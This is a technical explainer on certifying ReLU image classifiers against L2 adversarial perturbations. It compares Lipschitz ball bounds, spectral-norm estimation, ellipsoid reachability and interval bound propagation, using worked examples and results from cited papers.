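# Box and ball outer bounds for certifying ReLU networks against L2 perturbations

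## What it means to certify a ReLU classifier against an L2 perturbation

A change to an image that is too small for a person to notice can change the class a neural network predicts. Attacks search for such changes, but a failed search doesn't prove that none exist, and many defences looked sound until stronger attacks broke them. Certification seeks a proof that no change to a given image, up to a given size, alters the predicted class.

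One family of methods obtains this guarantee by enclosing all the values the perturbation can produce inside the network in a simple geometric set, such as a ball or a box. *Lipschitz-Certifiable Training with a Tight Outer Bound* (Lee, Lee and Park, 2020) combines the two shapes. Its guarantees are deterministic. Randomized smoothing, the main alternative for L2 perturbations, classifies many noisy copies of the input and gives a guarantee that holds with high probability.

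### The network and the margin

A ReLU network with $K$ layers takes an input vector $x$, here the list of pixel values of an image, and sets $z_0 = x$. Each hidden layer multiplies the previous vector by a weight matrix, adds a bias vector and replaces every negative entry by zero:

$$z_k = \max(0,\; W_k z_{k-1} + b_k), \qquad k = 1, \dots, K-1.$$

The map before the maximum is affine (linear plus a constant). The maximum is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, and the entries of $z_k$ are the activations of layer $k$. Convolutional layers fit the same formula, because a convolution is multiplication by a large matrix with many zeros and repeated entries. The last layer has no ReLU. It maps the penultimate layer's activations $z_{K-1}$ to the logits $\zeta = W_K z_{K-1} + b_K$, which are one score per class, and the classifier predicts the class with the largest logit.

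For an input whose correct class is $y$, the margin against a wrong class $m$ is $\zeta_y - \zeta_m$. The prediction is correct when every such margin is positive. Each margin is an affine function of the penultimate activations $z_{K-1}$, so if the set of possible activations is known, finding the worst-case margin only requires minimising an affine function over that set.

### Measuring the perturbation

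The L2 norm of a vector, written $\|v\|_2$, is its ordinary length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The L-infinity norm is the largest absolute value among the vector's entries. For the vector (3, 4), the L2 norm is 5 and the L-infinity norm is 4.

The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it multiplies the length of any vector, and it equals the largest singular value. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) has spectral norm 3. It sends (1, 1) to (3, 3), which is three times as long, and no vector grows by a larger factor. It sends (1, 0) to (2, 1), which is about 2.24 times as long, and leaves (1, −1) unchanged. The matrix turns a disc of radius 1 into an ellipse that reaches 3 units from its centre in one direction and 1 unit in the perpendicular direction.

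The perturbation set of an input $x$ at radius $\varepsilon$ is the set of all inputs $x'$ with $\|x' - x\|_2 \le \varepsilon$. Lee and colleagues do not restrict this set to valid pixel values, so a certificate also covers some vectors that are not images.

Their experiments use a radius of 36/255, about 0.14, on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, two collections of small colour photographs, and 1.58 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses the same values. With pixels scaled to run from 0 to 1, a radius of 36/255 lets an attacker change one colour value of one pixel by 36 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file, or all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by about two thirds of a step each. The much larger MNIST radius is enough to turn two pixels from black to white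 and a third pixel most of the way, or to shift all 784 pixels by about 14 steps each. Percentages at the two radii are therefore not comparable.

### What an outer bound proves

A layer's reachable set is the set of all activation vectors it can produce from inputs in the perturbation set. An outer bound is a simpler set that contains the reachable set.

An outer bound on the penultimate layer contains every activation vector that a permitted perturbation can produce. If the smallest margin over the bound is positive for every wrong class, the correct class wins under every permitted perturbation, and the input is certified. If the smallest margin is zero or negative for some wrong class, the test is inconclusive. The minimum may occur at an activation vector that some permitted perturbation produces, in which case an attack exists, or at a point in the bound that no permitted perturbation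 can produce.

The small matrix from above shows both cases. Let a network have one hidden layer with that matrix and no bias, let $x = (1, 1)$, and let $\varepsilon = 0.5$. The hidden activations at $x$ are (3, 3). Both neurons stay positive over the whole perturbation set, so the ReLU changes nothing, and the reachable set is an ellipse around (3, 3) that extends 1.5 along the direction (1, 1) and 0.5 along (1, −1). Now attach two different last layers:

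- Classifier A has margin $z_1 - z_2 + 1$, where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the two activations. The margin is 1 at $x$, and its smallest value over the ellipse is about 0.29. The input is robust.
- Classifier B has margin $7 - z_1 - z_2$. This is also 1 at $x$, but it falls to about −1.12 at the tip of the ellipse, near (4.06, 4.06). An attack exists.

The disc of radius 1.5 around (3, 3) contains the ellipse, so it is a valid outer bound. The smallest margin over this disc is −1.12 for both classifiers. This is also B's smallest margin over the ellipse, but it is a false alarm for A, whose margin is negative only at points of the disc outside the ellipse.

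A smaller disc, of radius 0.6, gives both classifiers a smallest margin of about 0.15, which is wrong for B because the disc leaves out the tip of the ellipse, where the attack is. The small disc is therefore unsound, since a sound set must contain every reachable point. The large disc is sound but not tight, because it contains many points that no input can reach. A set that isn't tight can fail to certify a robust network. An unsound set is worse because its certificates cannot be trusted, even when they happen to be true, as the small disc's certificate for A is.

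The same reasoning extends from one input to a whole dataset. Lee and colleagues define the robust error as the probability that some point of the perturbation set is misclassified, then replace the reachable set in that definition with an outer bound on the logits. This can only add failures, so it gives an upper bound on the robust error. They train the network to lower a smooth version of this bound, computed from the worst-translated logit, a vector of the smallest margins. Adversarial training fits a network to perturbed inputs found by an attack, which reduces a lower bound on the same error.

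### Certified accuracy and PGD accuracy

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly and for which the method proves robustness at the stated $\varepsilon$. Lee and colleagues call it verification accuracy. It depends on both the network and the outer bound, so a tighter bound can raise it without changing the weights.

An attack gives a figure from the other side. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeatedly moves the input in a direction that increases the network's error and pulls it back into the perturbation set whenever it leaves. Huang and colleagues ran it for 100 steps of length $\varepsilon/4$. PGD accuracy is the share of inputs that the network still classifies correctly after the attack. A stronger attack might break more of them, so this share is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, as certified accuracy is a lower limit:

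$$0 \;\le\; \text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{PGD accuracy}.$$

The gap between the two limits on robust accuracy, certified accuracy and PGD accuracy, can be very wide. Huang and colleagues report a CIFAR-10 network with four convolutional and three fully connected layers, trained only in the ordinary way. It classified 85.3% of the test images correctly without perturbation and 41.2% after PGD at radius 36/255, but its certified accuracy was 0.0%. For roughly two images in five, PGD found no successful attack and the certificate also failed, so it is unknown whether an attack exists. In the same comparison, the ordinarily trained networks on MNIST and Tiny ImageNet also had a certified accuracy of 0.0%, with PGD accuracies of 45.4% and 19.4%.

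### Why not compute the reachable set exactly

Each hidden neuron is either on, passing its input through, or off, outputting zero. Once the on/off pattern of all neurons is fixed, the network is affine, and minimising a margin over the inputs that share the pattern is a routine optimisation problem. Certification is difficult because $n$ neurons can have up to $2^n$ patterns.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a solver that delays deciding whether each ReLU is on or off for as long as it can. The solver proved properties of 45 prototype networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each with 300 ReLUs. Earlier dedicated tools had managed a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. The paper also argues that the verification problem is NP-complete, which Lee and colleagues cite as their reason for working with bounds. For NP-complete problems, a proposed solution is quick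 to check, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

The argument translates 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem, into a network. In 3-SAT, the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause joins three variables or their negations by "or". If $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$ are the values of a clause's three entries, with 1 for true and 0 for false, then $1 - \max(0,\, 1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3)$ equals 1 if at least one entry is true and 0 if none is. One ReLU therefore computes each clause, and the sum over all clauses equals the number of clauses exactly when every clause is satisfied. Deciding whether the network can produce that output therefore decides 3-SAT.

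Network inputs are real numbers, however, so the construction also needs a part that forces them to 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, showed that the part Katz and colleagues had designed for this accepts every value between 0 and 1. Their replacement uses two ReLUs to compute $|x - \tfrac12| - \tfrac12$, which is zero only at 0 and 1. They also repaired the proof that solutions are quick to check. Katz and colleagues had used the input itself as the solution to check, without showing that it can be written in few enough digits. Sälzer and Lange instead used the on/off pattern of the ReLUs, which leaves only a linear program to solve. The original result still holds, and they strengthened it by showing that finding a forbidden output is NP-hard even with one hidden layer and a single output.

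These proofs describe the permitted inputs by linear inequalities, which can define a box but not an L2 ball. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) proves that verification is coNP-hard for two-layer networks with one output whenever the set of permitted inputs contains an open set, as every ball of positive radius does. The hardness therefore comes from the ReLU layer and does not depend on the shape of the perturbation set. The problem is coNP-hard rather than NP-hard because one adversarial input is enough to refute robustness, while a proof of robustness has to cover all permitted inputs.

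A cleverer exact algorithm is also unlikely to help much in general. For networks of $\ell$ layers, width $n$ and input dimension $d$, the obvious method lists every region of input space on which the network is affine, in time that grows like $n^{(\ell-1)d}$. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, showed that this is essentially optimal under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the widely held assumption that 3-SAT has no algorithm faster than exponential. One hidden layer of 100 neurons divides a two-dimensional input space into at most 5,051 regions and a ten-dimensional one into at most about 19 trillion, and CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions.

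All of this concerns the worst case. Katz and colleagues found that in practice their solver could ignore many of the ReLUs, and most neurons may stay in one state throughout a small perturbation set. But unless P equals NP, no outer bound that is quick to compute and to minimise over can give the right answer for every network, so any such bound will fail to certify some robust inputs. Training can reduce these failures by steering the network towards weights for which the chosen bound is tight. The bound must then be fast enough to compute for every training image, repeatedly, as the weights change.

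### Carrying a set through the layers

Layer-by-layer methods bound the network's outputs one layer at a time. They start from the perturbation set, enclose its image under the first layer in a set of some fixed simple shape, enclose the image of that set under the second layer, and continue to the penultimate layer. Each step is sound if the new set contains the whole image of the previous one, and the procedure is sound if every step is. Each step may also add points that no input in the perturbation set can reach. The next layer is applied to these points too and may stretch them further, so looseness accumulates with depth.

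The shape of the outer bound determines how much computation it takes and in what way it is loose. A ball needs only a centre and one radius per layer, and each layer multiplies the radius by an upper bound on how much it can stretch distances. A box needs a lower and an upper limit for each neuron, which interval arithmetic computes. More complex shapes fit the reachable set more closely but take more time and memory. The methods below differ in which shape they carry through the layers, and so in how much computation they need and how many robust inputs they fail to certify.

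## Ball bounds from Lipschitz constants

A ball bound is centred on the layer's activation vector for the unperturbed input, which an ordinary forward pass computes. Its radius is derived from the layer's Lipschitz constant. A function has Lipschitz constant $L$ if the distance between any two outputs is at most $L$ times the distance between their inputs.

### The radius recursion

Suppose that every reachable activation vector of layer $k-1$ lies in the ball of radius $\rho_{k-1}$ around $z_{k-1}$. Layer $k$ first multiplies by $W_k$ and adds $b_k$. For any point $z'$ in the ball, the outputs for $z'$ and $z_{k-1}$ differ by $W_k(z' - z_{k-1})$, because the bias cancels. This difference has length at most $\|W_k\|_2\,\rho_{k-1}$, where $\|W_k\|_2$ is the spectral norm. The exact image of the ball is an ellipsoid whose longest half-axis has length $\|W_k\|_2\,\rho_{k-1}$. The ball bound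 replaces this ellipsoid with the smallest ball around the same centre that contains it.

The ReLU comes next. For any two numbers $a$ and $b$,

$$|\max(0,a) - \max(0,b)| \le |a-b|.$$

If both numbers are positive, their distance stays the same. If both are negative, it becomes zero, and if they have opposite signs, it shrinks to the size of the positive one. This holds for every entry of a vector, so ReLU never moves two vectors further apart. The radius therefore remains valid after the ReLU, and the centre becomes the ReLU of the old centre, which is $z_k$. Starting from $\rho_0 = \varepsilon$,

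$$\rho_k = \|W_k\|_2\,\rho_{k-1} = \varepsilon \prod_{i=1}^{k} \|W_i\|_2 .$$

For the earlier matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the recursion gives the disc of radius 1.5.

The product depends only on the weights and $\varepsilon$, so it can be computed once and used for every input. Certifying an input then takes a single forward pass, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) emphasise in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with controlled Lipschitz constants. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, wrote a certifier of this kind and verified its code against the definition of robustness. The certifier takes about 8 milliseconds per output, whatever the size of the network.

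### Three bounds on the margin

Several methods turn the ball around $z_{K-1}$ into a guarantee about the logits. Each gives an upper limit on how much a permitted perturbation can lower the margin. If the margin at $x$ exceeds this limit for every wrong class, the input is certified.

The crudest method bounds each logit separately. Let $L = \prod_{i=1}^{K}\|W_i\|_2$ be the product over all layers, including the last. The logit vector moves by at most $\varepsilon L$, so each logit does too. If the correct logit falls by $\varepsilon L$ while the wrong one rises by $\varepsilon L$, the margin shrinks by $2\varepsilon L$.

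Both changes cannot happen in full at once, because the logit vector as a whole stays in a ball of radius $\varepsilon L$. The margin against class $m$ is the inner product of the logits with a vector that has 1 in position $y$, −1 in position $m$ and zeros elsewhere. That vector has length $\sqrt2$, so the loss over the ball is at most

$$\sqrt2\,\varepsilon L .$$

A tighter bound skips the ball in logit space and minimises the margin over the ball in the penultimate layer. If $w_y$ and $w_m$ are the rows of $W_K$ for the two classes, the margin changes by $(w_y - w_m)\cdot(z' - z_{K-1})$ when the activations move to $z'$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the largest possible loss is

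$$\rho_{K-1}\,\|w_y - w_m\|_2 .$$

The formula is exact for the ball because the point of the ball furthest from the centre in the direction opposite to $w_y - w_m$ attains this loss. In logit space, the formula amounts to using the ball's image under the last layer, which is an ellipsoid, without enclosing it in another ball.

The ellipsoidal bound is never worse than the logit ball's, because the ellipsoid lies inside that ball. The vector $w_y - w_m$ is $W_K^\top$ applied to the vector with 1 in position $y$, −1 in position $m$ and zeros elsewhere, so its length is at most $\sqrt2\,\|W_K\|_2$. Multiplying this by $\rho_{K-1}$ gives the logit ball's bound, $\sqrt2\,\varepsilon L$.

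Bounding the margin from the logits can be much looser than bounding it directly over the penultimate ball. Suppose the last layer has rows (5, 1) and (5, 0), and the penultimate ball has radius $\rho_{K-1} = 1$. The spectral norm is about 7.11, so separate bounds on the logits allow the margin to fall by 14.2, and the logit ball allows it to fall by 10.05. The rows differ by (0, 1), so the largest possible fall over the penultimate ball is 1. Most of the spectral norm comes from the first activation, which moves both logits by the same amount and so does not change the margin.

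*Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (Fazlyab, Entesari et al., 2023) measured this effect in trained networks. It compared the average Lipschitz constant of the difference between two logits, bounded directly, with two substitutes, the sum of the two logits' own constants and $\sqrt2$ times the constant of the whole network.

| Dataset | Logit difference, bounded directly | Sum of the two logits' constants | $\sqrt2$ times the network's constant |
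|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 64.10 | 212.68 | 419.83 |
| CIFAR-10 | 11.26 | 18.30 | 23.43 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 9.46 | 14.77 | 60.37 |

All these values use a bound tighter than the product of spectral norms. With the plain product, the MNIST averages were 266.08 for the direct bound and 2,759.63 for the substitute with $\sqrt2$. The training loss contains the directly bounded constants, which probably favours the first column. The sum is smaller than the $\sqrt2$ bound on all three datasets, but not in general. For two perpendicular rows of length 1, the sum is 2 and the $\sqrt2$ bound is 1.41.

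### Lipschitz-Margin Training

In *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) made these certificates practical for large networks and trained networks to satisfy them. They credit Szegedy and colleagues with multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants, and they trace the condition on weight rows to Hein and Andriushchenko and to Weng and colleagues. Lee and colleagues credit Tsuzuku and colleagues with replacing the ball in logit space with the ellipsoid.

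Their training method chooses a target radius $c$ and adds $\sqrt2\,cL$ to every logit except the correct one before computing the usual loss. The correct logit then has to exceed the others by more than a perturbation of size $c$ could remove. The shifted logit vector is the worst-translated logit for the ball in logit space. A version for the ellipsoid adds a different amount to each wrong class's logit. The gradient of the loss also passes through $L$, so training can lower the loss either by widening the margin or by reducing the spectral norms. If $c$ is very large, the best network is a constant function, which is perfectly robust but useless as a classifier.

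They also gave rules for combining the constants of layers that add or concatenate their inputs. They treated batch normalisation, which rescales each activation, as another linear map. Earlier regularisation methods had ignored batch normalisation, although its rescaling can undo a constraint on the weights. Computing $L$ during training takes about as much computation as adding one example to each batch.

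Training made a large difference in their measurements on a convolutional network. After ordinary training, the product bound was 39.9 times their estimate of the true global Lipschitz constant. The median certified radius was 0.012, while an attack needed a median perturbation of 0.97. After Lipschitz-Margin Training, the ratio fell to 1.42 and the median certified radius rose to 1.02. Their estimate of the true constant is the steepest gradient that a search found, so it may be too low, which would make the ratios too high.

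The method also certified a radius of more than 0.029 for over half of the test images on a 16-layer residual network for photographs of house numbers. It lowered the network's accuracy on unperturbed images by about two percentage points.

### Where the ball is loose

A network with two hidden layers, no biases and two diagonal matrices shows how the product goes wrong:

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0 \\ 0 & 10 \end{pmatrix}.$$

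Take $x = (2, 2)$ and $\varepsilon = 1$. Every permitted input has positive entries, so the ReLUs change nothing. The first layer multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and divides the second by 10, and the second layer reverses both changes. The second layer's reachable set is therefore the original disc of radius 1.

The ball bound gives a radius of 100. After the first layer, the reachable set is an ellipse with half-axes 10 and 0.1, which the ball bound encloses in a disc of radius 10. The second layer stretches this disc vertically by a factor of 10, although the ellipse extends only 0.1 from the centre in that direction. The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is exact only if the direction one layer stretches most is also the one the next layer stretches most. Orthogonal layers avoid this problem because they preserve all lengths.

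Fazlyab and colleagues recover part of the loss by splitting the ReLU. For any number $v$, $\max(0, v) = \tfrac12 v + \tfrac12 |v|$, so

$$W_2\max(0, W_1x) = \tfrac12 W_2W_1x + \tfrac12 W_2|W_1x| .$$

The first term is linear, and its Lipschitz constant is half the spectral norm of the product $W_2W_1$. The second term's constant is at most half the product of the spectral norms of $W_1$ and $W_2$. For the diagonal matrices, the bound is 0.5 + 50 = 50.5 instead of 100. The bound never exceeds the plain product of the norms, and with one hidden layer it is at least half that product. On an MNIST network trained with the tighter bound, the plain product certified barely 1% of the test images at radius 1.58, while the tighter bound certified a substantial share.

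The ball is also loose because its radius $\rho_k$ is the same for every input, even though a neuron may respond strongly to perturbations of one image and be dead throughout the perturbation set of another. Lipschitz constants that hold only near a given input can reflect this difference. Lee and colleagues argue that training against a global constant penalises the network too heavily and keeps it from changing sharply near the boundaries between classes.

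Finally, the ball can include negative values, which a ReLU never outputs. Suppose a neuron's input is −4 at $x$ and the ball has radius 1.5. The input stays between −5.5 and −2.5, so the neuron's output is always zero. After the ReLU, however, the ball is centred at 0 in that coordinate and extends from −1.5 to 1.5. If the margin is that neuron's output plus 1, it equals 1 for every permitted perturbation, but its minimum over the ball is −0.5, so the certificate fails. The ball also includes impossible negative values for an active neuron with output 0.5, where it extends down to −1.

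### Power iteration and its trap

The recursion needs the spectral norm of every weight matrix. The standard method is power iteration, which starts with a random vector $u$ and repeats

$$u \leftarrow W^{\mathsf T}Wu, \qquad u \leftarrow u/\|u\|_2 .$$

The estimate of the spectral norm is $\|Wu\|_2/\|u\|_2$. Each round multiplies the component of $u$ along each singular direction by the square of the corresponding singular value, so the direction that $W$ stretches most eventually dominates. Tsuzuku and colleagues avoid writing out the matrix for a convolutional layer by computing $W^{\mathsf T}Wu$ as the gradient of $\tfrac12\|Wu\|_2^2$, which ordinary deep-learning software can do for any linear layer. During training, they run only one round per weight update, starting from the previous vector, because the weights change little between updates.

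The ratio $\|Wu\|_2/\|u\|_2$ is at most the spectral norm of $W$ for any nonzero $u$, so power iteration approaches the norm from below. This hardly matters for training, but a certificate requires an upper bound. If the estimate is too low, the ball is too small, and the certificate may be false.

Classifier B from the earlier example, which uses the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), shows the failure. Its margin, $7 - z_1 - z_2$, is 1 at $x$. At $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the correct spectral norm of 3 gives a margin loss of $3 \times 0.3 \times \sqrt2 \approx 1.27$, and an attack exists. If power iteration starts from (1, 0) and stops at once, it estimates the norm as 2.24. The computed loss is then 0.95, which is less than the margin, so the test wrongly certifies the input. One more round raises the estimate to 2.98, and the test no longer certifies the input.

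Stopping when the estimate no longer changes is safer but does not guarantee an accurate estimate. For this matrix, the estimate stays at 1 if power iteration starts at (1, −1). If it starts extremely close to (1, −1), the estimate changes so slowly at first that a stopping rule may accept it. A random start makes this unlikely. Convergence can also be slow when the two largest singular values are close. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of estimation methods, notes that power iteration assumes a single dominant singular value. In *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) ran power iteration to convergence with a tolerance of $10^{-5}$ before reporting certified accuracy.

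Tsuzuku and colleagues offer a correction with a probabilistic guarantee. If $R_k$ is the estimate of the squared spectral norm after round $k$, $n$ is the input dimension and $\Delta_k = n(R_k - R_{k-1})$, then the error in $R_k$ is less than

$$\tfrac12\left(\Delta_k + \sqrt{\Delta_k(4R_k + \Delta_k)}\right)$$

with a probability of more than $1 - \sqrt{2/\pi}$, about 20%. This is weak for one random start, but with 128 starts and the largest of the resulting upper bounds, the probability of failure is below $10^{-12}$.

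Tobler and colleagues avoid the problem with Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above. It uses the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, which is never smaller than the spectral norm. Each step replaces the matrix $M$ with $M^{\mathsf T}M$, which squares the spectral norm and makes the largest singular value more dominant. After $n$ steps, the $2^n$-th root of the Frobenius norm is an upper bound on the original spectral norm. For the matrix above, whose spectral norm is 3, the two methods give:

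| Steps | Power iteration from (1, 0) | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2361 | 3.1623 |
| 1 | 2.9837 | 3.0092 |
| 2 | 2.9998 | 3.0001 |

Gram iteration multiplies whole matrices, so it takes more computation than power iteration. With exact fractions, Tobler and colleagues needed 20 minutes for a network trained on Fashion MNIST, a set of small clothing images, and hours for one trained on CIFAR-10. The certified accuracies differed from those of Leino and colleagues' unverified program by 0.01 percentage points on MNIST, 0.03 on Fashion MNIST and 0.22 on CIFAR-10. Converged power iteration was therefore nearly right for these networks, although its accuracy was not guaranteed.

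The same program also had a far more damaging bug. It rescaled vectors incorrectly during power iteration, which made its Lipschitz constants much too small when a layer had tiny weights. Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary MNIST network and repeatedly halved the weights of one layer while doubling those of the next, which left the network's behaviour essentially unchanged. The program then reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at radius 1.58, but an attack found adversarial examples for 8,682 of the certified test images.

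Even when the spectral norms are correct, rounding errors in the network itself can make a certificate false. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) shows this by adding a large bias to the last hidden layer of an MNIST network and a compensating bias to the output layer. In exact arithmetic the two nearly cancel, but in 32-bit arithmetic they amplify the rounding errors about a million times. Of the 9,549 test images certified at radius 0.3, at least 24 had adversarial examples within that radius. On the unaltered networks, the same search found no false certificates at the standard radii. Murray's certifier adds a bound on the rounding error. It runs Gram iteration in 64-bit arithmetic, which is orders of magnitude faster than using exact fractions and still never underestimates the norm.

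### Ellipsoids with a shape matrix

The ellipsoid in the last layer should not be confused with methods that carry an ellipsoid through the whole network. Those methods describe a set by a centre $c$ and a symmetric shape matrix $P$ with no negative eigenvalues:

$$\{\,c + P^{1/2}u : \|u\|_2 \le 1\,\}.$$

A ball of radius $\rho$ has $P = \rho^2 I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Under an affine map, the centre becomes $Wc + b$ and the shape matrix becomes $WPW^{\mathsf T}$, with no loss of tightness. In the example with two diagonal matrices, $P$ starts as the identity, becomes diag(100, 0.01) after the first layer and returns to the identity after the second. The shape matrix gives the true radius of 1, while the ball bound gives 100.

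ReLU flattens the part of an ellipsoid where a coordinate is negative, so the result is generally no longer an ellipsoid. Keeping the old shape matrix is unsound. For example, a thin ellipse centered at (0, 0), with a half-axis of 1 along (1, −1) and of 0.1 along (1, 1), contains (0.7, −0.7). ReLU sends that point to (0.7, 0), which is well outside the ellipse. A ball avoids this problem because ReLU never increases L2 distances. However, ReLU can increase distances measured by the shape of an ellipsoid, so the method must find a new ellipsoid that contains the flattened set.

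*Reach-SDP* (Hu, Fazlyab and colleagues, 2020) finds such ellipsoids by semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation in which some of the unknowns are matrices with no negative eigenvalues. It bounds the future positions of a system, such as a drone, that a neural network steers. It describes each ReLU with input $v$ and output $z$ by the conditions $z \ge v$, $z \ge 0$ and $z^2 = vz$, and adds further conditions that link pairs of neurons. A weighted combination of these conditions gives one matrix inequality for the whole network. Any ellipsoid that satisfies the inequality contains every reachable position, and the solver minimises the ellipsoid's volume. Because the inequality covers the whole network, the method computes one ellipsoid per time step rather than one per layer.

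In their drone example, the network has two hidden layers of 32 neurons and the system has six state variables. The inequality involves a 77-by-77 matrix, and the method computes ten successive ellipsoids. The matrix has a row for every neuron, so its number of entries grows with the square of the network's size. The number of weights for pairs of neurons grows the same way, and a network with 10,000 neurons would have about 50 million pairs. Fazlyab and colleagues likewise say that semidefinite methods for Lipschitz constants are limited to small models.

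Even without the optimisation, a shape matrix takes a lot of memory for images. A convolutional layer that outputs 32 channels of 32 by 32 values has 32,768 activations, so its full shape matrix has more than a billion entries, whereas a ball needs only a radius. If the matrix depends on which neurons are on, each image also needs its own matrix.

Other reachability methods use different shapes but face a similar trade-off. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) uses hybrid zonotopes, sets built from continuous and binary variables that can represent a ReLU exactly. Their complexity grows with the number of neurons that can switch between on and off. To limit this complexity, the method replaces some of the exact ReLUs with a looser triangular region. It keeps the others exact because replacing all of them would make the bound too loose.

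## Box bounds from interval arithmetic

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes a lower and an upper bound for each neuron, one layer at a time. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) made IBP practical for training large networks.

### The interval rules

Suppose the activations of layer $k-1$ lie in a box with midpoints $\mu_{k-1}$ and radii $r_{k-1}$, where the radius of a neuron is half the width of its interval. The affine part of layer $k$ turns this box into one with

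$$\hat\mu_k = W_k\mu_{k-1} + b_k, \qquad \hat r_k = |W_k|\,r_{k-1},$$

where $|W_k|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. The ReLU then replaces every negative limit by zero, so the new limits are $\max(0, \hat\mu_k - \hat r_k)$ and $\max(0, \hat\mu_k + \hat r_k)$. Half their sum is the new midpoint and half their difference is the new radius.

For the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), an input box of radius 0.5 around (1, 1) gives both neurons a midpoint of 3 and a radius of 1.5.

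The affine rule needs two matrix multiplications, so computing the bounds takes about as much computation as two forward passes. Unlike the product of spectral norms, the bounds have to be recomputed for every input. On a small MNIST network, Gowal and colleagues measured 3.5 seconds per epoch for training with IBP, compared with 1.5 seconds for ordinary training, 8.5 seconds for adversarial training, and two minutes for an earlier certified method with a more elaborate bound.

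As with the ball, it is better to minimise the margin directly over the penultimate layer than to bound each logit first. Over a box, the margin against class $m$ can fall below its value at the midpoint by at most

$$\sum_i |w_{y,i} - w_{m,i}|\, r_i .$$

The last layer in the earlier example has rows (5, 1) and (5, 0). If both penultimate radii are 1, bounding the two logits separately gives a worst-case margin drop of 11, while the direct formula gives a drop of 1. Gowal and colleagues found that the direct formula gave a small but consistent improvement in their trained networks.

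### Exact for each neuron, loose for the layer

Both rules are exact for a single neuron, meaning that any narrower interval would exclude a value that some point in the previous box produces. An affine function on a box is largest at the corner that takes the upper limit where the weight is positive and the lower limit where it is negative. This maximum exceeds the value at the midpoint by the sum of $|w_i|\,r_i$. ReLU is nondecreasing, so it maps the limits of its input to the limits of its output.

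Box bounds are loose because interval arithmetic treats each neuron separately. Two neurons may reach their upper limits at different corners of the previous box, but the new box also contains the point where both are at their upper limits. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) gives the example $x - x$. If $x$ lies between 0 and 1, interval subtraction returns the interval from −1 to 1, although the answer is always 0. The same error occurs in a network if one layer copies $x$ into two neurons and the next subtracts one from the other. The box for those two neurons is a whole square, although their activations always lie on its diagonal.

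A box also discards the relation between a neuron's input and its output. This matters for unstable neurons, whose inputs can have either sign. If the input ranges from −1 to 1, the output ranges from 0 to 1, and the box allows an input of −1 with an output of 1. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) compares the box with the convex hull of the ReLU's graph, a triangle that excludes such pairs.

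Methods that track these dependencies need more computation. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) describes one that solves a separate optimisation problem for each bound on each neuron.

### Starting from an L2 ball

Gowal and colleagues applied IBP to L-infinity perturbations, which already form a box. An L2 ball must first be enclosed in a box, which can be done in two ways.

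The simpler way gives every input value a radius of $\varepsilon$, as *Certified Training* (Müller, Eckert et al., 2022) does for perturbations in any norm. With $n$ input values, the corners of this box are $\sqrt n\,\varepsilon$ away from $x$. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen et al., 2025) identifies this factor of $\sqrt n$, about 55 for CIFAR-10, as the reason verifiers designed for boxes can be so loose on L2 perturbations.

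The box that encloses the L2 ball is far too large at the standard radii. On CIFAR-10, it allows every colour value to change by up to 36/255, while the largest L-infinity radius that Gowal and colleagues tested was 8/255. On MNIST, the radius of 1.58 is larger than the range of a pixel, so the box around any image contains every possible image. No sound method that starts from this box can certify an MNIST image unless the network puts all images in the same class.

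The second way is to skip the input box and compute the limits of the first layer directly from the ball. If a neuron has weight row $w$, a perturbation changes its input by $w\cdot(x'-x)$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this lies between $-\varepsilon\|w\|_2$ and $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$, and perturbations along $w$ reach both ends. The exact radius is therefore

$$\hat r_{1,i} = \varepsilon\,\|w_i\|_2 ,$$

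where $w_i$ is row $i$ of $W_1$. The input box gives $\varepsilon\|w_i\|_1$ instead, where the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

The L1 norm of $n$ weights is between 1 and $\sqrt n$ times their L2 norm, and it reaches $\sqrt n$ times when all the weights have the same absolute value. A neuron in a 3-by-3 convolution over a colour image has 27 inputs, so the direct rule shrinks its interval by a factor of at most 5.2. For a neuron connected to all 784 pixels of an MNIST image, the factor can reach 28.

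IBP on its own can use this rule only in the first layer, because it has no ball in the later ones.

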